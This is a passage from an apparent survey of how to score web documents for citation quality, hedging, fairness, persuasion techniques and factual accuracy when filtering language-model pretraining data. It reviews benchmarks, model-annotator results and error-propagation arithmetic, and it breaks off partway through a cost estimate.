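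Labels based on existing citations are much worse outside the best Wikipedia articles. On 100 English sentences from random articles, a trained model's accuracy was 63% when measured against the original labels and 87% after the researchers corrected them by hand. About half of the sentences were originally labelled as needing a citation, compared with 85 after correction. On an ordinary web page, a missing citation is even weaker evidence that a claim doesn't need one.

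People also have preferences about what to cite, and models match them poorly. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two sentences should have a citation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choice about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Both models were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed", perhaps because the models had seen such tags in training. But only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed.

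None of these labels shows whether a citation supports its claim, or even whether the source exists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be made up. Such references often combine a plausible title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. A program can catch many of them by looking up the identifiers.

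A real source that does not support the claim, like the misrepresented health studies in Missci, is harder to catch because someone has to read it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that in ALCE, an older test of cited answers, the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers. A scorer that counts references would give supported and unsupported answers the same credit.

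### Hedging

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits a writer's commitment to a claim. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) ran a competition, *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, to detect hedges in biology papers and weasel words in Wikipedia, as in "Some people claim that this results in a better taste". Two linguists labelled the sentences independently, and a chief annotator resolved their disagreements. The best systems reached an F1 of 86% on the biology papers but only 60% on Wikipedia.

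The two lists share many words, including "may", "might", "suggest", "likely" and "possible". A scorer should reward "may" in a biology paper, where it often marks the limit of what an experiment showed, but in an encyclopedia it can introduce an opinion without evidence. Farkas and colleagues note that words on the Wikipedia list can also be justified in context, so annotators had to judge each use.

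*Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels* (Ganter and Strube, 2009) quotes a definition of hedging that covers both writers who are not fully committed to a claim and writers who do not want to express that commitment. Four annotators marked weasel words in 50 sentences with an overall kappa of 0.65, and kappas for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.80. This agreement is higher than for most persuasion techniques, but slightly below the usual minimum of 0.67. Wikipedia's own weasel tags were a poor substitute for annotators. Only 437 appeared in 168,923 sentences, partly because editors remove a tag once they have fixed the sentence.

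Some recent studies still measure hedging by wording alone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "perhaps" and "unclear" unless "not" or "never" appears in the three preceding words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract only hedges that would fit a sentence on any topic. The prompt excludes "most biographical accounts indicate" as too specific, although that phrase shows what the claim is based on.

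A score for hedging should also depend on whose work the writer doubts. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) separates authors' doubts about their own study from doubts about earlier work, which scientists can use to persuade readers. Without this distinction, a manufacturer that listed every doubt about research linking its product to cancer would score well for admitting uncertainty. The paper's system of handwritten rules classified sentences from scientific articles with 81% accuracy, better than the language models tested against it.

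### Treatment of opposing views

Wikipedia also supplies labels for neutrality, because its editors rewrite sentences that break its neutral-point-of-view policy. Some of these sentences favour one side of a dispute. Others contain puffery, which *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia* (Bertsch and Bethard, 2021) describes as overly positive phrases without a verifiable source. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 and two other models could recognise violations that editors had corrected. With the best prompt, accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

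In the same study, crowdworkers preferred models' rewrites of biased text to the editors' versions. The models usually removed the words that editors had removed, but also made many other changes. They could therefore make text sound neutral without reliably recognising what editors considered biased. But the researchers thought that the models sometimes applied the policy more faithfully than the editors did, so the editors may be partly responsible for the disagreement.

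Psychologists have long used another measure, integrative complexity. Trained coders score a passage from 1, for a single viewpoint with no qualification, to 7, for several viewpoints joined in an overall framework. The scale is designed to measure the structure of the reasoning, not its correctness, so an elaborate defence of a false theory can score higher than a short, accurate rebuttal.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) defines intellectual humility as recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. *Chrysalis* (2025), a study of learning with AI, used GPT-4o to label whether each participant's messages showed humility. In earlier work, the model's labels had matched human judgement more than 80% of the time, though this figure does not appear to correct for chance. On average, the same participants showed humility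 in 24% of their messages when an AI tutored them and 10% when they taught the AI. A filter based on this label could therefore favour students' questions over explanations.

Humble language does not guarantee better judgement either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with experts who assess neurodevelopmental disorders. The models scored 41.4 on a humility questionnaire and the experts 29.0, but the models were no more consistent than the experts in matching their decisions to their own assessments of how well patients functioned. Among the experts, humility scores were not associated with consistency.

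A text can also treat opponents too generously, by presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. To recognise this false balance, a scorer needs to know how strong the evidence is for each side as well as how much space each receives.

### A correct text that scores below an evasive one

Here are two invented texts on the same question:

> **Confident:** The measles vaccine does not cause autism. Autism is just as common among children who never had the vaccine.

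> **Evasive:** A 1998 paper in the *Lancet* suggested that the measles vaccine may be linked to autism. Many doctors disagree. The truth is perhaps more complicated than either side admits, and parents may wish to consider both views.

The confident text is correct, as studies of hundreds of thousands of children have shown. The evasive text omits that the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010 and presents a settled question as open. Suppose a scorer gives one point for each visible sign of good practice.

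| Sign | Confident text | Evasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Names a source | 0 | 1 |
| Hedges its claims | 0 | 1 ("may", "perhaps") |
| Mentions an opposing view | 0 | 1 ("Many doctors disagree") |
| Total | 0 | 3 |

Checking the reference would not correct the ranking, because the paper exists and did suggest a link. Penalising hedges would correct it, but would also penalise a biologist who honestly reports a tentative result.

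Scoring hedging requires checking whether the writer's confidence fits the facts, which cannot be done from the wording alone. Suppose readers take the confident text to mean a 2% probability that the vaccine causes autism, and the evasive text to mean 40%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

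| Text | Error if the vaccine does not cause autism | Error if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (2%) | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 | (0.02 − 1)² ≈ 0.96 |
| Evasive (40%) | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |

The wording gives only the two probabilities. Which text has the smaller error depends on whether the vaccine causes autism.

Calibration applies the same idea to many claims. About 70% of the claims a writer calls 70% likely should be true. Suppose two columnists each make ten predictions with the word "probably", and readers take it to mean 70%. If seven of the first columnist's predictions come true but only three of the second's do, only the first is well calibrated. A hedge counter would give both the same score.

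Hedging can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. Human authors may hedge more accurately, but anyone scoring documents would have to check that separately for each kind of text.

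### What pretraining scorers measure now

A developer can already use the propella-1 models to score large numbers of documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, intended audience and the presence of personal data. Idahl and colleagues defined these properties in a rubric of about 8,000 words and have released about three billion document annotations.

Idahl and colleagues tested the distilled models against Gemini-3-Pro's labels for 3,000 documents, without human annotations. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.779 overall, an average of weighted kappa, F1 and a measure of overlap. They acknowledge that the distilled models and Gemini may share errors that human annotators would reveal. They had not yet tested whether filtering with the labels improves a trained model.

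The 4-billion-parameter version takes about 10 hours to label a million documents on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. At that rate, three billion documents would take about 31,000 chip-hours, which a large cluster can finish quickly. In one run, 3,936 older chips labelled roughly 500 million documents in about three and a half hours. Most of the computing goes into reading the documents, so adding a property for honesty would take little extra computing, though defining and validating it would be much harder.

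None of the 18 properties measures manipulation or honesty. The closest are "reasoning indicators" and "commercial bias", each with five levels. For reasoning, the top level requires an argument with several steps, and the next requires explanations of how or why something happens. The rubric also suggests a shortcut, which is to give a document at least the second-highest level if words such as "because", "therefore" and "hence" appear five times per thousand tokens. A conspiracy theory could easily meet this standard even if its inferences are unsupported.

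The commercial bias scale runs from "none" to "pure marketing", and its rubric includes whether a text mentions alternatives and drawbacks. This criterion resembles fairness to opponents, but only where someone is selling something. A party manifesto has no obvious place on the scale because it neither sells a product nor fits the description of "none", which is objective, informational text. A separate property identifies opinion pieces, but a developer who removed them all would lose fair arguments along with unfair ones.

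Idahl and colleagues describe two earlier systems, QuRating and DataMan. QuRating uses a language model to judge which of two texts is better on each of four qualities, then converts the comparisons into numerical ratings for a corpus of 260 billion tokens. DataMan scores 14 quality criteria and covers 447 billion tokens. Comparing two texts can be easier than giving one an absolute score, but a model that tends to rank polite evasion above blunt accuracy would produce ratings with the same bias.

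### A trial rubric for fairness

The following rubric is an invented illustration, not part of any of these systems. It covers only how a text treats people who disagree with its conclusion.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores or misstates the opposing view, or attacks the people who hold it |
| 1 | Mentions the opposing view without giving its main reason |
| 2 | Gives the main reason in terms that opponents would accept |
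| 3 | Also answers that reason, or concedes what it cannot answer |
| Not applicable | The text takes no side, or there is no serious dispute |

Two invented editorials can test it:

> **A:** Harlow Bay should close the High Street to cars and lorries. Shopkeepers object that they could no longer receive deliveries, and for the furniture shop this is a real problem. Letting lorries in before ten each morning would solve most of it.

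> **B:** Harlow Bay should close the High Street to cars and lorries. Shopkeepers object that customers would have to walk from the car park in the rain. That is true on wet days, but most people own an umbrella.

The rubric handles empty politeness well, giving a 1 to an editorial that says only "some shopkeepers have concerns, and every view deserves respect". Editorials A and B both appear to deserve 3, since each gives an objection, accepts part of it and answers it. But if the shopkeepers' main concern is deliveries, B should score 1 because it answers a weak objection instead.

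An annotator who has only the two editorials cannot know which objection is the main one. Removing the word "main" from the rubric would make it easier to apply, but writers could then earn full marks by answering the weakest objection they could find. If the word stays, annotators have to find out what the shopkeepers think, for example from council minutes. The "not applicable" label also requires outside knowledge. An annotator who doesn't know that there is no serious scientific dispute over whether the measles vaccine causes autism could give the confident text a 0 for leaving out the other side.

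## Tests of language models as annotators of persuasion techniques

Trained people need almost an hour to label one news article for persuasion techniques, so only a machine could label a pretraining corpus. Researchers test machines on three tasks. Flagging means deciding whether a document or paragraph contains any technique. Span identification means marking the phrases that contain one. Technique classification means naming the technique, either in a phrase people have already marked or in a whole paragraph or article. For the earlier paragraph about Mayor Lind, the correct answers would be "yes" for flagging, "reckless rule" for span identification and "loaded language" for technique classification.

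### Competition results up to 2025

Most published scores come from competitions in which teams label texts without seeing the reference labels. In 2019, teams had to find and name techniques in one step, and the best F1 was only 0.25. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* therefore separated finding the spans from naming their techniques. The 2021 edition used memes, where the picture often matters, so it is less relevant to web text. In 2023, Piskorski and colleagues asked teams to name the techniques in each paragraph of a news article. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a return to finding and naming spans together. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) covers parliamentary debates and social media posts in five Slavic languages.

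| Competition | Task | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2020 | Find spans | 0.52 |
| SemEval-2020 | Name the technique in a given span (14 techniques) | 0.62 |
| SemEval-2023 | Name the techniques in a paragraph (23) | 0.38 in English; 0.27 (Greek) to 0.55 (Italian) |
| CheckThat! 2024 | Find and name spans (23) | 0.09 in English; 0.30 in Arabic |
| SlavicNLP 2025 | Flag a paragraph | 0.86 to 0.96, by language |
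| SlavicNLP 2025 | Name the techniques in a paragraph (25) | 0.30 to 0.49, by language |

The scores for naming techniques are micro-averages, which pool all labels, so common techniques count most. Macro F1 weights every technique equally and is usually much lower. The best English result in 2023 was a micro F1 of 0.38, with a macro F1 of 0.13. The 2020 winner scored 0.77 on loaded language and 0.74 on name calling, but only 0.23 on causal oversimplification and 0.25 on the merged class of whataboutism, straw man and red herring. A filter for flawed arguments would therefore rely on some of the labels that machines assign least accurately.

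The Arabic result in 2024 looks better than the English one partly because loaded language makes up 61% of the Arabic labels. The winning system's macro F1 in Arabic was 0.08. Only two teams took part that year, but the organisers also ran their own system, which ranked among the top three on the 2023 test, and it scored 0.08 in English. The reference labels may partly explain the low scores, since agreement between annotators of the English test set was low before consolidation (alpha of 0.17).

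Flagging seems much easier, and the organisers of the Slavic task call it relatively simple. But techniques were so common in their test data that a program could score well by flagging everything. The table compares the score for flagging everything, calculated from the published counts, with the scores of the best entry and of the system in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025). That system used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and was the only flagging entry based purely on prompting.

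| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | F1 from flagging everything | Best entry | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

In four languages, the best systems clearly did better than flagging everything would, although the Croatian test had only 74 paragraphs. In Russian, the winning system did only slightly better.

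### Prompted models and trained classifiers

The prompted system came last at flagging paragraphs in four languages and second to last in Bulgarian. Jose and Greenstadt accepted a technique only if the model quoted the phrase word for word and reported a confidence of at least 0.99, which may have made the system miss paragraphs. But the same team had the best macro F1 at naming techniques in every language except Croatian, with scores from 0.21 to 0.32. The system may have done better at this task because a prompt can define a rare technique, while a trained classifier has to learn it from a handful of examples. Piskorski and colleagues consider performance "still below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

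In 2023, Kilian Sprenkamp and colleagues ran one of the first tests of GPT-4 as an annotator of persuasion techniques, asking it which of the 14 SemEval-2020 techniques occurred anywhere in an article. Its F1 score was 0.58. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) gave newer models the same kind of task and compared them with classifiers trained on the labelled articles.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
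|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to explain each choice | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | not reported | not reported | 0.63 |

DeBERTa is far smaller than Gemini, so a small classifier can match a large prompted model on articles like those it was trained on. Creanga and colleagues present both results as improvements on the 2020 winner's 0.62, but the tasks are too different to compare. The winner had to name the technique in each marked phrase. Here, a model that reported loaded language was right if the article contained any. Gemini scored 0.94 on loaded language but 0.18 on bandwagon. Stronger models have since appeared and may score higher.

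Other studies also favour training. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* compares GPT-4.1-nano and three 14-billion-parameter models on propaganda tweets, and reports that models that did poorly when prompted became competitive classifiers after fine-tuning. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) cites work by Maram Hasanain and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to mark propaganda spans in news, as evidence that models struggle when given few or no examples.

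None of the competitions scored an individual annotator against the reference labels, so it is hard to say how far models fall short of people. The Indian news data of Afroz and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Pairs of annotators matched each other's spans with an overlap F1 of 0.63 on 20 deliberately difficult articles. The best fine-tuned model reached 0.41 on the test set with all techniques weighted equally and 0.54 with common ones weighted more heavily.

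### Reasoning guided by human labels

Afroz and colleagues wanted a detector that explains each decision before making it. The articles they used cover two controversies in India, the protests over a citizenship law and the farmers' protests. Smears are the most common of the 20 techniques, with 851 of the 3,922 marked phrases, while loaded language has only 342.

The method, called ReCoT, uses the human labels to select good explanations:

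1. A model with 24 billion parameters reads each article, writes out its reasoning and marks phrases.
2. A program scores the marked phrases by their overlap with the annotators' phrases.
3. The model tries again, this time with its reasoning about two other articles as examples. The new reasoning replaces the old only if the score improves.
4. After 25 rounds, the researchers put a few of the surviving explanations into the prompt as examples for labelling new articles.

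ReCoT does not change the model's parameters. On Indian news, it raised average F1 from 0.263 without examples to 0.364, compared with 0.412 after fine-tuning. Under the SemEval scoring rules, which count overlap differently, ReCoT scored higher than the fine-tuned model (0.277 against 0.210).

On the PTC, the best version of ReCoT scored 0.200, no better than a prompt with one ordinary example and worse than a rival method for improving prompts, which scored 0.233. Afroz and colleagues suggest that this is because the corpus covers too many topics, so the sampled explanations often concern unrelated events. But explanations developed on Indian news worked slightly better on the PTC than those developed on the PTC itself, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

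The explanations became more convincing after refinement. Nine of the dataset's annotators rated 20 of them before and after, and the share rated good for sticking to the right technique rose from 0% to 83%. But the F1 scores were modest, so a fluent, well-organised explanation can still accompany the wrong phrase. An auditor of a corpus filter should therefore check its decisions against independent labels as well as read its reasons.

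### When people see a model's suggestions

The hybrid scheme of Sahitaj and colleagues raised agreement on the main technique in a tweet from an alpha of 0.12 to 0.59. The annotators only chose one label for the whole tweet and did not correct the phrases and techniques suggested by the model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also spread the second sample across the labels the model had predicted, so that rare techniques would appear. These tweets may have been clearer examples than those in the first round, which were sampled at random.

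The model's suggestions were fairly stable. When the researchers shuffled the order of the definitions and examples in the prompt, the label for the whole tweet stayed the same in all five runs for 94% of tweets, and the technique labels for phrases stayed the same for 81%. The suggestions were not always correct, though. Out of 4,534 tweets that earlier annotators had called propaganda, the model marked nothing in 94. On rereading these, the researchers saw clear propaganda in 30, although readers without the context could have mistaken it for opinion or news. Most of the others were news reports, discussions or opinion pieces, so the human labels for those were probably wrong.

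Sahitaj and colleagues then tried distillation, training four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the large model's output. The best student found the teacher's phrases with an F1 of 0.67, allowing small differences in wording, and 0.40 if the technique also had to match. A corpus filter built this way would combine the teacher's errors with the student's errors in imitating it. It would also inherit any political bias in the teacher, as the researchers acknowledge, because the training uses no human labels.

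They also warn of automation bias, where people may rely on a suggestion instead of thinking for themselves. A direct test would mix wrong suggestions with right ones and count how often annotators accept the wrong ones.

### Systematic errors

Models often flag strong words regardless of how a text uses them. In the Indian data, the model flagged "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a passage where annotators had found no technique. Such wording is common in legal reporting. The model also missed a passage that dismissed a government promise as "just a lollipop and a show-off". Sarcasm like this may contain no obviously emotional word.

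The detector in *When Agents Persuade* wrongly flagged 80 of 553 ordinary articles written by Llama-3.1 (14%) and none written by GPT-4o. The flagged Llama articles contained an average of 2.6 techniques, compared with 2.2 in the other Llama articles and 1.2 in GPT-4o's. A false-alarm rate measured on writing with few techniques may therefore be much too low for writing that uses more of them.

Even a perfect detector of persuasion techniques would flag a great deal of legitimate text. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) found at least one technique in 50% of the sentences in the corpus's Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46% of those in the Polish ones, so a rule that removed any document containing a technique would delete almost every debate.

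Prompt wording can greatly change how many techniques a model flags. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each choice, it found more of the techniques but also wrongly flagged many more. For every 100 techniques present in the articles, the plain prompt produced about 71 correct labels and 61 wrong ones, while the explanation prompt produced 95 correct and 163 wrong. Asking a model to explain why a technique is present may encourage it to find one. The effect varied by model, and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly with the same request. In the Slavic competition, one team had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the definitions of the techniques and got much better results than with the originals. Developers therefore need to validate the exact prompt and model they intend to use.

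Evidence of political bias is more indirect. Sahitaj and colleagues cite work by Sebastián Vallejo Vera and Hunter Driggers on how party cues affect models' labels, and note that models may be more systematically biased than human annotators on political subjects. None of these propaganda studies tested a model on matched texts from opposing sides. The tweets in Sahitaj and colleagues' dataset concern Russian propaganda, so a classifier trained on them could learn to associate propaganda with one side's vocabulary.

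Performance also varies by language, but the competitions do not isolate the cause, because genre, training data and annotators changed along with the language. In 2023, the organisers supplied no Greek training data, and the best Greek score was half the best Italian one. In 2025, scores for naming techniques were low in Russian, but the Russian texts were social media posts, while those in the other languages were parliamentary debates.

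### One manipulative document in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of a million documents are manipulative, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not manipulative | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged documents are manipulative, a precision of 14%. If half of the million documents were manipulative, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. Precision measured on test sets like the Slavic one, in which 32% to 75% of paragraphs contain a technique, is therefore much higher than it would be on the open web. With the 14% false-alarm rate that Llama's articles produced, precision in the example would fall to about 5%.

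Deleting every flagged document would still lower the share of manipulative documents from 1% to 0.2%, but it would also remove 5% of the honest ones. A developer with text to spare might accept that loss if the errors were random, but they probably would not be. Suppose 50,000 of the honest documents are speeches, charity appeals and opinion pieces, and the detector flags 60% of these but only 2% of the other honest documents. The overall false-alarm rate would still be about 5%, but the corpus would lose most of its honest advocacy, and a model trained on the rest would see few examples of people arguing both passionately and fairly.

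A less drastic option than removing flagged documents is to sample them half as often as the rest. This would leave a manipulative share of about 0.6% and lose the equivalent of 24,750 honest documents instead of 49,500. It uses a weak but real signal, since a flagged document in the example is about 66 times as likely to be manipulative as an unflagged one. It also keeps some text from emotional genres in training, although the bias against them remains.

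The developer could also base the weights on the detector's scores, provided those scores are first adjusted for the base rate of manipulative documents. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of manipulative and honest documents gives a page a well-calibrated 90% probability of being manipulative, which is odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1 document in 100 is manipulative, the odds become 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A developer who used the unadjusted 90% would reduce the page's weight far too much.

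A second check on the flagged documents would help more. If a larger model reread all 57,500 with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 6,400 manipulative and 2,475 honest documents would remain flagged, a precision of 72%. The larger model would need to read only about 6% of the corpus. But a model trained or prompted with the same technique definitions would probably mislabel many of the same speeches and appeals, so the gain would be smaller. Developers can estimate the gain by having people label a random sample of the documents that both models flag.

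## Labelling factual claims across a web corpus

To check whether a document is true, a developer would have to break it into factual claims and compare them with outside evidence. Detectors of persuasion techniques do not do this. Researchers have built systems for every part of fact-checking, but mostly for political speeches, social media posts and chatbot answers, which differ from ordinary web pages.

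### One paragraph, step by step

Consider an invented paragraph from a page dated March 2026:

> The new council has been a breath of fresh air. Since 2023 it has cut the waiting list for council homes by 40%. Last spring it also bought the old cinema. The mayor calls this the best record in the county.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Extract the claims | The waiting list, the cinema and the mayor's remark; the first sentence is opinion |
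| 2. Make each understandable on its own | "Harlow Bay council cut its waiting list for council homes by 40% between 2023 and March 2026", and so on |
| 3. Decide which are worth checking | The waiting list |
| 4. Retrieve evidence | Council records show 1,000 households waiting in 2023 and 700 now |
| 5. Give a verdict | False: the list fell by 30% |
| 6. Combine the verdicts | None of the checked claims is correct (0 out of 1) |

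If the developer had checked all three claims, and the council did buy the cinema and the mayor did make the remark, the paragraph would have scored 2 out of 3. A long page can likewise score well despite a serious falsehood if it also makes dozens of correct but trivial claims, so the score depends heavily on which claims are counted and how they are weighted.

### Extracting claims and restoring their context

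*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that prompts a language model in three stages. The model first drops sentences with nothing checkable and trims opinions from the rest. It then looks for wording with more than one meaning and discards the sentence if the intended meaning is unclear from context. Claimify might discard the mayor's remark because "this" could mean housing or everything the council has done. Finally, the model splits what remains into standalone claims and puts any inferred words in brackets.

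The researchers compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Two of the three, SAFE and VeriScore, come from systems that score the factual accuracy of chatbot answers. All four extractors used GPT-4o.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changes once missing context is added |
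|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99% | 88% | 89% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 97% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 26% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89% | 92% | 20% | 13.0% |

VeriScore rarely extracts an opinion but misses almost half of the checkable details, while SAFE and DnD capture most of the details but also most of the opinions. All four methods lose context about equally often. For the last column, the researchers searched Google for evidence on each extracted claim and on a version with its full context restored, then compared the verdicts. In a further 8% to 10% of cases, both versions were rated "supported", but the evidence for the extracted claim did not support the full version. For example, an extractor might turn a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy into the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect". A page about a Miller who designs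 buildings could then count as evidence for that claim.

GPT-4o also did most of the grading, although the researchers agreed with nearly all of its decisions in small manual checks. Copilot's answers are tidier than most web pages, but three annotators still had to practise before they agreed on which sentences in them contain a factual claim. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) reports that annotators sometimes disagreed about how many claims a sentence contained.

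### Which claims are worth checking

A statement is check-worthy if it is a factual claim important enough to verify. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues) introduced ClaimBuster to help journalists choose such claims, because a typical fact-check takes about a day to research and write. ClaimBuster sorts sentences into three classes: check-worthy factual sentences ("He voted against the first Gulf War"), unimportant factual sentences ("Next Tuesday is Election day") and non-factual sentences ("But I think it's time to talk about the future"). A sentence's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the check-worthy class.

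The training data come from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, report that 24% of the sentences were check-worthy, 10% factual but unimportant and 66% not factual. They relied on the best 101 of 405 paid participants, mostly students, who mislabelled only 5% of the test sentences hidden among their tasks. But the researchers selected them for agreeing with three experts on those same sentences, so the 5% understates their error rate. At least one of them skipped about a fifth of the remaining sentences as too uncertain to label.

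CheckThat!, an annual competition, has offered check-worthiness tasks since 2018. In the 2024 edition, annotators considered whether a text contained a verifiable claim and whether it could do harm before deciding if it was worth checking. The table gives the best scores reported in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024). For comparison, it also gives the F1 a program would get by flagging every text, calculated from the published counts.

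| Language | Texts | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Debate sentences | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Dutch | Tweets about climate change | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Arabic | Tweets about the war on Gaza | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The best Arabic system was therefore barely useful. The 2026 edition of CheckThat! has no check-worthiness task. Teams instead trace the studies behind scientific claims, verify claims about numbers and dates, and generate full fact-checking articles (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

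Newer scores look much better. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it has consequences for society, is controversial, could influence people or comes from a prominent source. A small trained model was right 92% of the time across 16 languages, compared with 79% for the best prompted model, although the prompted models were already old. The trained model's accuracy fell to 87% on four languages it had not seen in training.

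The trained model scored 97% on formal text, but this may be weak evidence that it can judge a claim's importance. All the formal check-worthy examples came from fact-checking material, while the formal examples in the other class were Wikipedia sentences, which Hyben and colleagues treated as common knowledge. A classifier could therefore score well by telling the two kinds of source apart. Treating Wikipedia as common knowledge also means that even a false sentence from it would be labelled as not worth checking.

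Agreement on check-worthiness varies by setting. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (2020), kappa was over 0.9 for whether a tweet contained a factual claim and 0.8 for whether a professional should verify it. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which applies ClaimBuster's three classes to hate speech, reports an alpha of 0.54. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found labels for political speeches much more subjective than labels for rumours or for Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) notes that even fact-checking organisations choose largely different claims. In the debate data it examined, "We are up 400,000 jobs" was labelled check-worthy in one transcript but not in another.

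Public interest may be the wrong test for choosing which claims to check in a training corpus. A model could learn a wrong boiling point from a chemistry tutorial, even though no journalist would check it.

### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

A language model can't reliably recall the evidence for or against a claim. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to support or refute political statements with headlines from major news outlets. A news search found no similar headline for 97% of GPT-4o mini's complete citations. Today's models know more, but few would know local facts such as the length of a town's housing list.

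Searching the web introduces a different problem because sources can conflict. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, took 3,180 claims with clear verdicts from fact-checkers and retrieved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims (19%), and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. Conflict is probably rarer for everyday claims, since fact-checkers choose disputed ones. The annotators also judged sources poorly, rating as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as unreliable.

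People can reach different verdicts even after looking at the evidence. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) compared users' notes on tweets with experts' fact-checks. The two agreed in 2,022 cases and disagreed in 449, an agreement rate of 82%.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose a corpus contains 100 false claims that matter. The first three rates below are Claimify's, and the other three are assumptions.

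| What must go right | Rate | False claims still on course |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor captures the claim | 88% | 88 |
| The extracted version follows from the page | 99% | 87 |
| Missing context does not change the verdict | 89% | 78 |
| The classifier selects it for checking | 80% | 62 |
| The search finds decisive evidence | 85% | 53 |
| The model reads the evidence correctly | 90% | 47 |

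Every step works at least 80% of the time, but the whole chain catches fewer than half of the false claims. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error loses the claim. In practice, the same hard claims may fail at several steps, which would make the total loss smaller.

False alarms also accumulate. If the system wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a page with ten checked claims, all true, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one "false" verdict. Deleting a page only after two "false" verdicts would reduce this to about 9%, but would keep pages with a single serious falsehood.

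### What checking a billion pages would cost

Claimify extracted about 31 claims per Copilot answer, so 30 per web page is a reasonable guess. We assume each claim needs five searches, as in SAFE, and 5,000 tokens of model processing. We also assume that searches cost $1 per thousand and tokens cost $0.10 per million.

- Claims: 1 billion pages × 30 = 30 billion
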